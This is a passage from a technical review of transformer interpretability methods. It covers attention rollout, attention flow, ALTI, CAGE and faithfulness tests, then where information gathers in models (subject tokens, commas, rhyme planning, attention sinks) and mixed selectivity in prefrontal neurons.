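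Flow also takes a lot of computation. Abnar and Zuidema report that it grows in proportion to the square of the number of layers and the fourth power of the number of tokens. Rollout's computation grows in proportion to the number of layers and the square of the number of tokens. If a text becomes 100 times longer, rollout needs 10,000 times as much computation and flow may need 100 million times as much. Metzger and colleagues needed between one and about two seconds per prediction for a single short sentence in GPT-2. They suggest saving time by merging layers or grouping tokens, for example by treating "predict" and "ed" as one node. If tokens are grouped, however, the map no longer has single tokens as its units.

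### Different weights can give the same output

*On Identifiability in Transformers*, by Brunner, Liu and colleagues, contains a more basic objection. In a long enough text, a head would give exactly the same output with many different sets of attention weights.

When a position attends to n tokens, an attention head's output there is aT, where a is the row of n attention weights and T has one row for each token, containing its value vector after the head's output projection. These rows span at most d dimensions, where d is the size of the head (64 in BERT-base). If n is greater than d, some rows are linear combinations of others, so there are nonzero vectors z for which zT = 0. The weights a + z then give the same output as a.

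To be valid attention weights, the entries of a + z must also add up to one, and none can be negative. The entries of a already add up to one, so those of z must add up to zero, which leaves at least n − d − 1 dimensions to choose from. Softmax makes every entry of a positive, so a small enough z can't push any of them below zero. For 128 tokens in BERT-base, the alternatives fill at least 63 dimensions.

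For example, suppose a head in layer 1 has size one, and its values for "key", "to" and "cabinets" are 1, 2 and 3. At "cabinets", the weights (0.2, 0.6, 0.2) and (0.4, 0.2, 0.4) both give an output of 2, so replacing one set with the other would change nothing later in the model. But the rollout would change from (0.20, 0.44, 0.36) to (0.26, 0.32, 0.42), and the main source would be "cabinets" instead of "to".

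Brunner and colleagues therefore subtract the part of a that has no effect on the output and call the remainder effective attention. In the small example, both sets of weights have the same effective attention, about (0.14, 0.29, 0.43). These numbers don't add up to one, and in other cases some can be negative. Abnar and Zuidema proposed building attention graphs from effective attention, but a negative weight can't be a proportion or a capacity.

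In BERT, effective and raw attention are identical for texts of up to 64 tokens, and their correlation falls as texts get longer. The difference can change conclusions. For example, raw attention in BERT's middle layers peaks at SEP, a special token that marks the end of a text segment. This peak disappears in effective attention, which means it had no influence on the output.

The proof undermines the step that rollout depends on, which is to read a weight as a share of the output. The model's weights still aren't arbitrary, since the queries and keys determine them, and they keep a causal meaning. If someone changes the value vector at "to" and holds the attention weights fixed, the head's output changes in proportion to the weight on "to", so weights of 0.6 and 0.2 predict different results.

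### Is flow a fair division of credit?

Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2021), in *Attention Flows are Shapley Value Explanations*, tried to give attention flow a firmer theoretical basis. The Shapley value is a rule from game theory for dividing a team's payoff among its players. A player's Shapley value is the average amount the player adds to the payoff on joining the team, taken over every possible joining order. The rule gives nothing to a player that never adds anything and equal credit to interchangeable players.

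Removing one word at a time, as blank-out does, offers no such guarantee. If two words carry the same cue and either alone is enough, removing one changes nothing, so both score zero. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky proved that one-at-a-time removal, raw attention and rollout don't give Shapley values except in degenerate cases. They argued that attention flow does, if the players are tokens in the same layer and the payoff is the total flow.

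Their proof assumes that blocking the flow through one token doesn't affect the flow through the others. Metzger and colleagues point out that tokens in the same layer can compete for capacity elsewhere in the network. This happens in the "key to cabinets" example. Alone, "key" adds 0.40 to the flow, but it adds only 0.15 if "to" is already included and 0.05 if both other tokens are. Averaging each token's contribution over all orders gives Shapley values of 0.225 for "key", 0.375 for "to" and 0.40 for "cabinets". The separate flow was larger for "to" than for "cabinets", so the two methods give different main sources.

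Metzger and colleagues restore the connection by calculating a separate flow for each token and defining the payoff as their sum. They acknowledge that this makes the result trivial. Even a fair division would only divide up attention, because the payoff doesn't reflect whether the prediction is correct, as Ethayarajh and Jurafsky themselves note.

### ALTI: better edges

Ferrando, Gállego and Costa-jussà (2022), in *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer*, kept rollout's multiplication but replaced the edge weights. Their method, ALTI, uses Kobayashi and colleagues' division of an attention block's output yᵢ into vectors tᵢⱼ, one from each position j. The contribution of position j is

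cᵢⱼ = max(0, ‖yᵢ‖₁ − ‖yᵢ − tᵢⱼ‖₁) / Σₖ max(0, ‖yᵢ‖₁ − ‖yᵢ − tᵢₖ‖₁),

where ‖·‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of a vector's entries. A position gets a high score if its vector is close to the output. A long vector that points in the wrong direction gets a low one, which is an advantage over measuring length alone.

To evaluate the methods, the researchers removed up to half of the tokens, starting with the highest-ranked, and measured the average fall in the probability of the model's prediction. This average is called comprehensiveness, and higher is better. For BERT on short film reviews, rollout scored 0.074, the best gradient method 0.223 and ALTI 0.317. On predicting verb number, with data from the same collection that Abnar and Zuidema used, rollout scored 0.108, the best gradient method 0.317 and ALTI 0.372. Rollout's success in the six-layer encoder didn't extend to BERT, at least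 by this measure.

Ferrando and colleagues also tried multiplying Kobayashi and colleagues' contributions, which are based on vector length, across layers. This scored 0.134 on the film reviews, while a version of ALTI that used the same type of norm but measured closeness to the output scored 0.300. Both versions multiply the layers together in the same way, so much of rollout's weakness in encoders seems to come from its edge weights.

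ALTI still does not account for how feed-forward blocks change the content. It also stops at the last hidden state, before the classifier, so it can show that a word contributed to that state but not whether the word made a particular answer more or less likely.

### CAGE: a graph of the written text

Rollout, flow and ALTI trace information through the layers of a single run. In a chain of thought, information also travels through the text the model has already written. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (Walker and Ewetz, 2025) introduced CAGE, which traces this second route with a graph. The nodes are the tokens of the prompt and the generated text, and any existing attribution method can supply the edges.

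Suppose the first generated token depends 80 per cent on prompt word p and 20 per cent on prompt word q. The second depends 10 per cent on p, 30 per cent on q and 60 per cent on the first generated token. Earlier methods count only the direct influence of the prompt, which makes q look three times as important as p for the second token. CAGE also counts the influence that passes through the first token, so p's share is 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.58 and q's is 0.42.

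For a whole text, CAGE sets negative scores to zero and scales the scores for each generated token to add up to one. If A is the resulting matrix, the total influence is

Y = A(I − A)⁻¹ = A + A² + A³ + …,

where the powers of A cover paths of one step, two steps and so on. The sum ends after finitely many terms because a token can depend only on earlier ones.

Walker and Ewetz tested CAGE with five attribution methods on Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models of 3 to 8 billion parameters. The tasks were copying facts, answering questions that need several steps, and solving arithmetic problems. They deleted prompt sentences in order of score and measured how fast the probability of the original output fell. In all 120 comparisons, the probability fell faster with CAGE's ranking than with the same attribution method's direct scores. The average improvement was 11 per cent on the first two tasks and 16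 per cent on arithmetic.

For the arithmetic problems, they also knew which sentences mattered, because they had inserted distractors that read "Unrelated sentence." They counted a relevant sentence as covered if its score was between 0.5 and 1.5 times an equal share. CAGE improved coverage in 17 of 20 comparisons, and the average gain across all 20 was 40 per cent. The largest gains were for attribution methods whose coverage had been very low without CAGE, and coverage with CAGE ranged from only 0.15 to 0.64.

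Because these tests change only the prompt, they support CAGE's ranking of prompt sentences but don't show that the influence passed through the particular intermediate steps in the graph. Setting negative scores to zero also removes any sign that one step counted against another. Walker and Ewetz report that keeping negative scores made the totals explode or change sign, so removing them was partly a practical choice.

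### How researchers test faithfulness in decoders

An attribution is faithful if it reflects what the model relied on. Most tests remove or keep the highest-scoring tokens and measure the effect, but the result can depend heavily on how the test is done.

*Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (Huang and Chan, 2026) found a flaw in a popular pair of tests that keep or remove each token at random, with a probability based on its attribution score. A method that gives high scores to everything keeps more of the text and can look better for that reason alone. On film reviews with a Llama model, random scores kept an expected 80 words and Value Zeroing kept 8. Random scores beat every established method in the test of whether the kept words were enough to preserve the prediction.

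Huang and Chan correct this by raising all of a method's scores to a power, chosen so that every method keeps the same expected fraction of the text. They repeat the test for fractions from 5 to 95 per cent. On five datasets with Llama and Mistral models, no method was clearly best at finding words sufficient for the prediction. Most methods beat random scores only when more than half of the words remained. When they removed the high-scoring words instead, random scores matched or beat three of the eight methods on each model.

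They also distinguish two versions of the test. The model recalculates its attention weights after the change in one version, while the other keeps the original weights fixed, as Value Zeroing does. Keeping the weights fixed is closer to what a map of information flow describes.

The results also depend on what, if anything, replaces the removed tokens. *ICE* (Basu and Chakraborty, 2026) compared each explanation with 50 random sets of the same number of tokens, either deleting the remaining tokens or replacing them with tokens from other texts. For one Llama model judging whether one sentence follows from another, the attention-based explanation beat 86 per cent of random sets under deletion but only 43 per cent under replacement. Across seven models and four English datasets, 18 of 56 explanations did worse than random under deletion.

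Basu and Chakraborty also applied random comparisons to written reasoning steps in ten recent models. An older type of test disagreed with theirs in 53 of 120 cases, and in 49 of those only the older test gave a pass. Removing almost any text damages the output, so a large effect alone is weak evidence that an explanation picked the right text. The deletion tests for CAGE show that it is better than earlier attribution methods. They don't compare it with random sets of sentences, so they don't measure how much better it is than chance.

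### From sources to meaning

Even a perfect map of sources would not show what each source contributed. If 20 per cent of the information at the position of "cabinets" comes from "key", that share could be the grammatical number of "key", its topic or its place in the sentence. Finding out which of these it is requires an intervention such as activation patching.

A list of sources also doesn't show how the model combined them. Huang and Chan give the example of a negative film review that contains the phrase "very little positive". Several attribution methods highlight "positive" but miss "very little", which reverses its meaning. An attribution map could score all three words correctly and still not show that the first two negate the third.

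A map that highlights the words a person would pick may not be more faithful to the model. Using about 400 examples for each of three models, Basu and Chakraborty detected no correlation between an explanation's faithfulness and its overlap with the words that human annotators had marked, though their sample was too small to rule out a weak correlation.

The same limitation applies to written reasoning. A faithful map of Levy and colleagues' altered Catalan record would trace each number to the right earlier entries but wouldn't show that the entries are off by 10.

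## How far does information spread, and where does it gather?

Information about a stretch of text often gathers at the token that ends it, such as the last token of a name, the comma after a clause or the final token of a prompt. Sometimes the information has moved only a token or two. In poetry, a token can hold information about a rhyme that the model has not yet written. Researchers find these tokens by decoding hidden states and by intervening on them, and the two methods sometimes disagree.

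### From a name to its last token

*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022) used a method called causal tracing to find the hidden states that carry facts in GPT2-XL, a 48-layer OpenAI decoder. For example, the model should continue the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" with "Paris". Causal tracing runs the model on this prompt three times. The first run is normal, and the researcher saves every hidden state. The second run adds random noise to the embeddings of the subject's tokens, here "Eiffel Tower", which usually stops the model from giving the right answer. The third run uses the same noise but restores one saved hidden state. If the probability of "Paris" recovers, that hidden state carried enough information about the subject to produce the answer.

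Across 1,000 factual statements, restoring a hidden state at the last token of the subject had a strong average effect over a range of layers. The pattern persisted when the researchers also added noise to the following token, which tested whether the effect arose only because the last subject token was the last one with noise. There were exceptions, such as "Madame de Montesson", where the decisive token was "Madame". Integrated Gradients, a gradient-based attribution method, gave scattered scores and did not show the importance of the last subject token.

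The same site appears in other models. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022) found a similar structure in GPT-J, an open decoder with six billion parameters. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) found that the last subject token also matters in Qwen and DeepSeek models, although in Qwen-based models early attention contributed more there than the feed-forward blocks did. The causal mask is probably not the full explanation. It makes the last token the first position that can draw on the whole name, but *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) found the same site in four models that generate text by filling in blanks, and such models usually let every position draw on the whole text.

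According to *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (2023), feed-forward blocks first add many attributes of the subject to its position, and attention later extracts the requested one. In a decoder, the hidden states at "Tower" in "Eiffel Tower" are the same whether the rest of the prompt is about the tower's city, height or architect. So a probe that found "Paris" there would not show that the model was about to write it.

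### Clauses and worked examples

Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023), in *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, studied GPT-2 Small and Pythia, a family of open research models. They found a direction in the hidden states that separates positive from negative text, and 60 adjectives were enough to estimate it. A hidden state's position along this direction reflects context as well as the word itself. In "You never fail", the hidden state at "fail" starts out negative in GPT-2 Small and turns positive by the tenth layer. They saw this kind of reversal in 78 to 100 per cent of 27 examples with negation, depending on how they estimated the direction.

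Sentiment also collected at words that have none of their own. In prompts such as "I thought this movie was incredible, I enjoyed it. Conclusion: This movie is", GPT-2 Small copied sentiment from the adjective and the verb to the second "movie", and the final position then drew on all three words. To measure how much these intermediate positions matter, Tigges and colleagues had a Pythia model classify real film reviews and removed the sentiment direction from its hidden states. Removing it everywhere eliminated 76 per cent of the model's above-chance accuracy, and removing it only at commas eliminated 36 per cent.

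Punctuation doesn't play this role equally in all models. *Punctuation and Predicates in Language Models* (2025) set hidden states to zero at chosen positions while models answered questions. In the later layers of GPT-2, zeroing almost every position except the full stops and question marks left performance high, and zeroing only those marks made it collapse, so the marks were both sufficient and necessary. In a DeepSeek model, punctuation was both only in the first layer. In a Gemma model, it was sufficient in three layers but necessary in none of them.

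Label words can collect information from the longer stretch of text before them. In *Label Words are Anchors*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) gave GPT2-XL and GPT-J worked examples before each question, such as a film review followed by the label "Positive". They then stopped the label words from attending to anything before them. This changed the models' answers considerably when done in the first five layers, but made little difference when done in the last five layers or to randomly chosen other words.

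In deeper layers, the attention weights from the final position to the labels predicted which label the model would choose, with an AUC near 0.8 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). This is only a correlation, but it is supported by a further experiment in which Wang and colleagues replaced the examples with stored hidden states from the label words. The model ran 1.8 times as fast with only a small loss in performance. An attribution map that traced an answer back to "Positive" would identify the right position, but a reader could easily miss that the position held information from a whole review.

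### Which tokens best preserve the preceding text?

Facts, sentiment and labels each involve one kind of content. Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Microscope*, measured instead how well the hidden states at a single position allow a decoder to reconstruct everything before it. They combined the hidden states from all layers at position i into one vector eᵢ and passed it to a trainable copy of the original model, which tried to write out the preceding tokens. The score is

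Cᵢ = −log P(w₁, …, wᵢ₋₁ | eᵢ),

where w₁ to wᵢ₋₁ are the true preceding tokens. A lower score means a better reconstruction.

Punctuation marks and determiners such as "the" had the lowest average scores on random Wikipedia passages in every OPT, Phi and Llama model tested. Nouns had some of the highest. This fits the evidence from BERT, where determiners kept less of their own input than nouns did. The scores may differ because the model has to predict the next word from each position. Many nouns could follow "the", and only the earlier text narrows the choice, whereas a comma or a preposition is often a safe guess after a noun.

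Every hidden state in principle identifies the text before it, so the score measures how easily one particular decoder can recover that text, not whether the model uses it. Razzhigaev and colleagues looked for evidence of use by deleting function words and punctuation from the prompts of two benchmarks. MMLU consists of multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, while BABILong-4k scatters relevant facts through up to 4,000 tokens of mostly irrelevant text. In one condition, OpenAI's GPT-4o deleted only those function words and punctuation marks it judged unnecessary for the meaning. The table gives the average accuracy of four models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters.

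| Deleted from the prompt | MMLU | BABILong-4k |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 40.3% | 38.7% |
| Articles | 39.3% | 37.3% |
| Punctuation | 39.2% | 34.8% |
| Function words | 35.1% | 32.9% |
| Function words and punctuation | 34.1% | 31.6% |
| GPT-4o's selection | 38.0% | 34.2% |

Even GPT-4o's cautious deletions lowered accuracy, by about 2 points on MMLU and more than 4 on BABILong-4k. But deleting a word removes both its meaning and anything the model would have stored at that position, and it also damages the sentence's grammar. Razzhigaev and colleagues report no comparison with deleting equal numbers of nouns or random words. Determiners also gave some of the best reconstructions, yet deleting articles lowered accuracy by only about one point, which fits poorly with the idea that lost storage explains the damage. The comma experiment by Tigges and colleagues is better evidence of storage,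 because it left the text unchanged and removed only one kind of content from the hidden states.

### Arithmetic at the last token

In *All for One*, Mamidanna, Rai and colleagues (2025) found that Llama-3-8B can solve problems like "42 + 20 − 15 =" in one step without computing an intermediate result, such as the sum of 42 and 20, at the position of "20". They looked for the least communication between positions that still let the model solve problems of the form A + B + C, with numbers from 0 to 100.

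In the first 15 of the model's 32 layers, the researchers kept information about the other numbers from reaching each position. They replaced the position's hidden state with an average over other problems that had the same form and the same token at that position. This average preserves what the model computes from the token and the general format. In the next two layers, only the last position could attend to the others. In the remaining layers, it could attend only to itself, except that all positions could still attend to the marker that opens the text. The restricted model correctly answered 99.5 per cent of the problems that the full model solved.

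Mamidanna and colleagues removed 59 of the 64 attention heads in the two transfer layers, and accuracy was still 95.5 per cent. Three of the most important heads attended to the first, second and third numbers respectively. The answer became readable at the last position around layer 24, several layers after the numbers had arrived there.

This shows that the late transfer is sufficient, though the full model might also use other routes. Mamidanna and colleagues therefore tested the full model by blocking the last position's attention to the earlier numbers and symbols in only the first of the two transfer layers. Performance fell sharply on every type of problem.

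The pattern found for A + B + C was much weaker in some other problems and models. The full model correctly answered 99.8 per cent of addition problems about people with cookies, but the restricted model matched it on only 0.5 per cent of them. The restricted model also failed when the sum was in a line of Python code. In both cases, information from some of the surrounding text probably has to reach the positions of the numbers before the final transfer. Two older models, Pythia and GPT-J, needed seven or eight transfer layers for A + B, and even then their restricted versions reproduced only about 62 and 65 per cent of the correct answers.

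### A rhyme at the line break

A hidden state can also contain information about text the model hasn't written yet. The best-known example comes from Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, which was completing a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". At the line break, before the model had written any of the second line, features for "rabbit" and "habit" became active. (A feature here is a pattern in the model's activations that researchers can match to a concept.) Changing these features at the line break changed the rhyme, but the same change at other positions had no effect. The planned word also influenced the words that led up to it.

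In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) tested whether open models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families do the same. They first trained linear probes on the hidden state at the line break to predict the rhyme word, which came about eight tokens later on average. Probes that looked eight tokens ahead in ordinary text did no better than guesses based on word frequency, but the probes did far better on couplets. In the largest model of each family, the line break was clearly more informative about the rhyme word than the first token of the new line.

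They then replaced the hidden state at the line break with one from a couplet with a different rhyme. In Gemma-3-27B, this switched the output to the other rhyme in up to 63 per cent of samples. In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, it had almost no effect in any layer, even though the probes had detected the rhyme at the line break. Those two models switched only when Ma and Rui changed the hidden state at the last word of the first line, so the models were still taking the rhyme from that word.

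Gemma-3-27B also relied on that word in its early layers, but around layer 30 the causal effect moved to the line break. Ma and Rui traced the move to five attention heads in layers 28 and 30, three of which gave at least 95 per cent of their attention to the last word. Replacing the output of all five heads at the line break changed the rhyme in 46 per cent of samples, while replacing only the top one, two or three had almost no effect. These estimates are rough because they are based on only five pairs of prompts. At the most effective layer, the success rate ranged from 40 to 90 per cent across pairs.

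Steering, which adds a chosen vector to the hidden states, gives similar results. *What's the plan?* (2026) used it to change the rhyme, or the answer to a question, in many models. Ma and Rui report that, in most open models with up to 30 billion parameters, the method located planning at the last word of the line. So the line break is an important position in some models, but researchers can't assume it plays the same role in all of them.

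### Do models prepare for later tokens?

Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, distinguish two reasons why a hidden state might help with later text. In pre-caching, the model computes something at one position because it will be useful later, even if it doesn't help with the next token. In what they call breadcrumbs, the model computes only what helps with the next token, and the same information happens to be useful at later positions. Pre-caching requires only that training has rewarded the model for preparing, not that the model intends to prepare.

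In ordinary training, an error at one position also adjusts the computations at earlier positions that contributed to it. Wu and colleagues blocked the adjustments to earlier positions, so each position learned only to predict its own next token. They call this myopic training. If a myopic model does as well as an ordinary one, pre-caching isn't needed.

The first experiment used an artificial task that rewards preparation. At each position, the model receives a number x and usually only has to repeat it. With probability p, it must instead add up sin(10x) for the previous ten numbers. A two-layer model computes this sum much more accurately if it has already computed each sine at the position where the number appeared. With p at 0.01, there is a 90 per cent chance that a given sine will never be needed. The ordinary model still learned to compute the sines in advance and had an error of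 0.096, against 1.10 for the myopic model and 1.26 for a model that always answers zero.

On natural text, preparation mattered much less. Wu and colleagues trained small GPT-2 models and measured their loss, or prediction error. The ordinary model's loss was 3.28 and the myopic model's was 3.40, while a model that couldn't use earlier positions at all had a loss of 5.33. The myopic model therefore kept about 94 per cent of the ordinary model's improvement from using context.

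The gap between ordinary and myopic training grew with model size in Pythia models of up to 2.8 billion parameters. These runs started from models that had already had ordinary training, so part of the gap may come from having to undo the effects of that training. Even the largest of these models is small by current standards, and the experiments used texts of only 64 tokens.

Later work supports both explanations in different settings. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) examined features in Google's Gemma 2 and trained linear maps to predict tokens up to five places ahead. Features best explained by pre-caching contributed less to these predictions than features that directly helped predict the next token. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) found that models generating strings from a formal grammar mostly encoded information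 about the next few tokens, while models that had to find a path encoded information about tokens much further ahead.

Being able to predict future text from a hidden state is therefore weak evidence that the model is preparing for that text. The rhyme information at Gemma's line break is stronger evidence, because changing it changes how the next line ends. But that information might also help the model choose the line's first word, in which case breadcrumbs could explain it.

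### How much has to travel?

Most predictions don't need distant information. *Short-Context Dominance* (2025) measured how much of the preceding text a model needs to predict the next token correctly and with confidence. For about 80 to 90 per cent of the contexts tested, the last 32 to 96 tokens were enough. Short contexts were also enough for most predictions in government reports, meeting transcripts and book chapters. A model may still use more text than it needs. The predictions that do need longer context can also be the important ones, for example when an answer depends on a condition stated many pages earlier.

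Many attention heads also move very little information, because they put most of their attention weight on an attention sink, usually the first token. If that token is a standard opening marker, its hidden states are the same for every prompt, so no information specific to the prompt can gather there, however much attention it receives.

*Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo et al., 2025) argues that attention sinks are useful because they limit mixing between positions. Repeated averaging makes the hidden states at different positions more alike, and a head that attends to a sink adds almost nothing to the mixture. For example, when the previous token is an apostrophe, one head in the first layer of Gemma 7B attends sharply to it and copies a large vector. Otherwise, the head attends to the opening marker, whose value vector is very small.

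Sinks were more common in larger models. In the Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion parameters, 46 per cent of heads gave the first token at least 80 per cent of their attention on average. That share rose to 73 per cent at 70 billion parameters and 78 per cent at 405 billion. Sinks also became more common with longer training texts, and small models trained on passages of 128 tokens formed almost none.

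To test the effect on mixing, Barbero and colleagues changed one word of a prompt, such as "greatest" to "best", and tracked how far the change spread through Gemma 7B. It spread much further when they removed the opening marker. This supports their explanation, but removing the marker may have disrupted the model in other ways. In a small model whose training inputs always included the marker, removing it raised the loss from 2.69 to 7.56.

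Other designs can limit mixing without a sink. One is a gate, a learned multiplier that can shrink a head's output to almost nothing. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) found that gates eliminated sinks when they depended on the current hidden state, but not when they were fixed or depended only on the token or its position. This suggests that sinks let a model switch heads off according to context, which is compatible with Barbero and colleagues' account. But the result counts against their stronger claim that sinks are necessary for learning from long contexts. *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026) even argues that first-token sinks make it harder to retrieve relevant information from long texts, because they restrict how queries and keys can distinguish tokens.

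Rizwan, Salam and Uddin (2026), in *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?*, review evidence on longer texts. In a model with 15 billion parameters, gating cut the average attention to the first token from 46.7 to 4.8 per cent. With texts of 128,000 tokens, the gated model scored 58.8 on RULER, a test of retrieval from long contexts, against 31.7 without the gate. In their own experiments, the strength of the sink and the model's bias towards information at the start or end of a text changed independently. Removing a sink may therefore not make a model use its context evenly. However, their models had only about a million parameters, and gating didn't have its published effect on sinks at that scale.

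Some recent models also store context in a different way. Kimi K3, a Chinese model that accepts a million tokens, uses linear attention in 69 of its 93 layers. Instead of keeping separate keys and values for every position, such a layer maintains one state of fixed size. In the simplified version that Rizwan and colleagues built, the state after token t is

Sₜ = Diag(aₜ)Sₜ₋₁ + kₜvₜᵀ,

where aₜ controls how much of the old state survives, and kₜ and vₜ are the key and value of the current token. Later tokens read from this combined state and can't look up an earlier position separately. Within these layers, stored content no longer belongs to any one position. Methods that look for a storage token can work as before only in the other 24 layers, which still use full attention.

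### How to read a position

Saying that a position "contains" information can mean that the information is present, that the model uses it there, or that the model stores it for later positions. Each of these claims needs its own test.

| Claim | Test | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Present | Decode the information from the hidden state and compare the result with a suitable baseline | The rhyme at the line break in Llama-3.1-70B |
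| Used there | Change the information in the hidden state and measure the effect on the next token | The numbers at the last token in Llama-3-8B |
| Stored for later | Keep the text fixed, change what later positions can read from this one, and measure later outputs | Sentiment at commas in Pythia |

Changing a hidden state can affect both the next token and what later positions read. A researcher can isolate the position's role as storage by leaving its own computation intact and blocking later positions from attending to it. The block has to cover enough layers because, as *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* notes, the information may already have reached later positions in an earlier layer.

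One hidden state can also hold different information for different purposes. At "Tower", the model may store the city for a later question while using the grammar of the phrase to predict that a verb comes next. A successful probe alone shows only that the information is present, though its position can suggest where it came from. For example, negative sentiment at a comma probably comes from the preceding clause.

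## What does mixed selectivity in the brain teach about choosing a unit?

Many neurons in the higher areas of the brain respond to several things at once, so neuroscientists have also had to ask whether they are using the right unit. Their work supports reading many neurons together and asking what other parts of the brain can extract from them. It doesn't show that tokens are bad units, because a neuron corresponds to one number in a hidden state, while a token marks a position in a text.

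### Pure, linear and nonlinear selectivity

According to the traditional neuron doctrine, single neurons are the brain's structural and functional units. Researchers looked for the specific feature of the world that activated each neuron and treated it as the neuron's function (Vaccari, Diomedi and colleagues, 2022, *New insights on single-neuron selectivity in the era of population-level approaches*). This approach worked very well in the early visual cortex.

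It worked less well in the prefrontal cortex, an area at the front of the brain important for following rules and planning. Fusi, Miller and Rigotti (2016) note that training a monkey on one demanding task engages about 40 per cent of randomly sampled prefrontal neurons. If each neuron could serve only one task, the monkey would run out of neurons after two or three. They conclude that many of these neurons do several things depending on the context, a property they call mixed selectivity.

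Suppose a and b are two variables that can each be 0 or 1, such as which of two pictures a monkey sees and which of two rules applies. A neuron's average response to the four combinations can always be written as

r = c₀ + c₁a + c₂b + c₃ab.

- A neuron with *pure selectivity* responds to one variable only, as in r = 5 + 3a.
- A neuron with *linear mixed selectivity* responds to both, but the effects simply add up, as in r = 5 + 3a + 2b.
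- A neuron with *nonlinear mixed selectivity* responds to the combination, as in r = 5 + 3a + 2b + 4ab. Here the picture changes the response by 3 under one rule and by 7 under the other.

### Why exclusive-or needs nonlinear mixing

The exclusive-or (XOR) of a and b is 1 if exactly one of them is 1, and 0 otherwise. A monkey would have to compute it if, for example, one rule reversed the meaning of the pictures.

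The simplest model of a downstream neuron is a linear readout, which multiplies its inputs by fixed weights, adds them up and fires if the total exceeds a threshold. If its only inputs are a and b, with weights w₁ and w₂ and threshold θ, it can't compute exclusive-or. To do so, it must stay silent when both inputs are 0, so θ can't be negative, and fire when only one input is 1, so w₁ and w₂ must each exceed θ. But then w₁ + w₂ also exceeds θ, and the neuron wrongly fires when both inputs are 1. Adding neurons with linear mixed selectivity doesn't help, because any weighted sum of their responses is still a weighted sum of a and b, plus a constant.

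One more input, from a neuron that fires only when a and b are both 1, solves the problem:

| a | b | ab | a + b − 2ab |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The extra neuron's response can be much messier than this. The response r = a + 2b + 3ab has no obvious label, but the readout (5a + 7b − 2r)/3 also gives exclusive-or. A researcher who studied only this neuron might dismiss it as noise, even though the computation depends on it.

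To see this geometrically, we can plot each combination as a point whose coordinates are the neurons' responses. With one neuron for a and one for b, the four points are the corners of a square. A straight line can produce 14 of the 16 ways to sort these points into two groups, all except exclusive-or and its opposite. The third neuron lifts one corner out of the plane, and a flat surface can then produce all 16. Neuroscientists say the representation has higher dimensionality, meaning that it takes more axes to specify where the points lie.

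### The experiment with two remembered objects

In 2013, a team including Fusi, Miller and Rigotti reported the best-known evidence for this idea. Two monkeys saw two objects, one after the other with a delay after each, and then took a memory test. In recognition blocks, the monkey saw another sequence and released a bar if it matched the first. In recall blocks, it saw three objects and had to look at the two it remembered, in the right order. The first object was one of four and the second was one of the other three, so with two kinds of test there were 24 conditions.

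The team analysed 237 neurons from the lateral prefrontal cortex. Most responded to at least one of the three variables, and many had nonlinear mixed selectivity. One neuron responded mainly to objects A and D when they came second, but only in recall blocks and only after object C.

The researchers then tested whether the neurons together contained information that analyzing them one at a time would miss. They added noise that made each neuron's average response the same in recognition and recall blocks but preserved the differences between individual conditions. By the usual definition, no neuron was now selective for the kind of test. A linear classifier that used all the neurons to identify the kind of test started at chance, but its accuracy rose steadily during the trial as the monkey had more to remember. The researchers also recovered the identity of each object after removing selectivity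 for it in the same way.

To estimate dimensionality, the team counted how many ways of sorting the conditions into two groups a linear classifier could learn. They trained classifiers on some trials and tested them on others. If N is the estimated number of sortings that work, the dimensionality is

d = log₂ N.

There are 2²⁴, or about 16.8 million, ways to sort 24 conditions into two groups, so d can't exceed 24. In the delay after the second object, the estimate of d reached 24. The estimate for a simulated population of purely selective neurons with the same amount of noise stayed below 8. A downstream neuron could therefore learn at least 65,000 times as many classifications from the mixed population.

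Part of this estimate relies on constructed neurons. To see how N would grow in populations of more than 237 neurons, the team created new neurons by relabelling the objects. For example, they took a real neuron's responses to A, B, C and D and assigned them to trials with B, D, A and C. They checked that this didn't add artificial dimensions, but the method assumes that a larger sample would contain similar neurons with other preferred objects. The estimate therefore describes what a larger population of the same kind could support.

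The 2013 team also combined neurons recorded at different times as if they had been active together, which removes any noise that the neurons share. Shared noise can matter because, if it makes the population's activity look like the response to a slightly different stimulus, adding more neurons can't average it away (Panzeri, Macke and colleagues, 2015, *Neural population coding*). The 2013 team reported that ignoring correlations between neurons had little effect on how accurately they decoded the variables.

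Dimensionality also fell when the monkeys made mistakes. The team could test this only in recall blocks, which had 12 conditions, using the 121 neurons with enough error trials. The estimated dimensionality was close to 12 on correct trials and significantly lower on error trials, yet the classifier identified both objects just as accurately on both kinds of trial. The difference in dimensionality disappeared when the researchers removed the nonlinear part of the neurons' responses, but remained when they removed the linear part. So on error trials the neurons still encoded the objects but combined that information differently with the rest of the task.

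This is only a correlation, because the team didn't manipulate dimensionality. Something else, such as a lapse of attention, might have caused both the errors and the fall in dimensionality. But the result is an example of a probe finding information even though the behaviour that depends on it has failed.

### How general is mixed selectivity?

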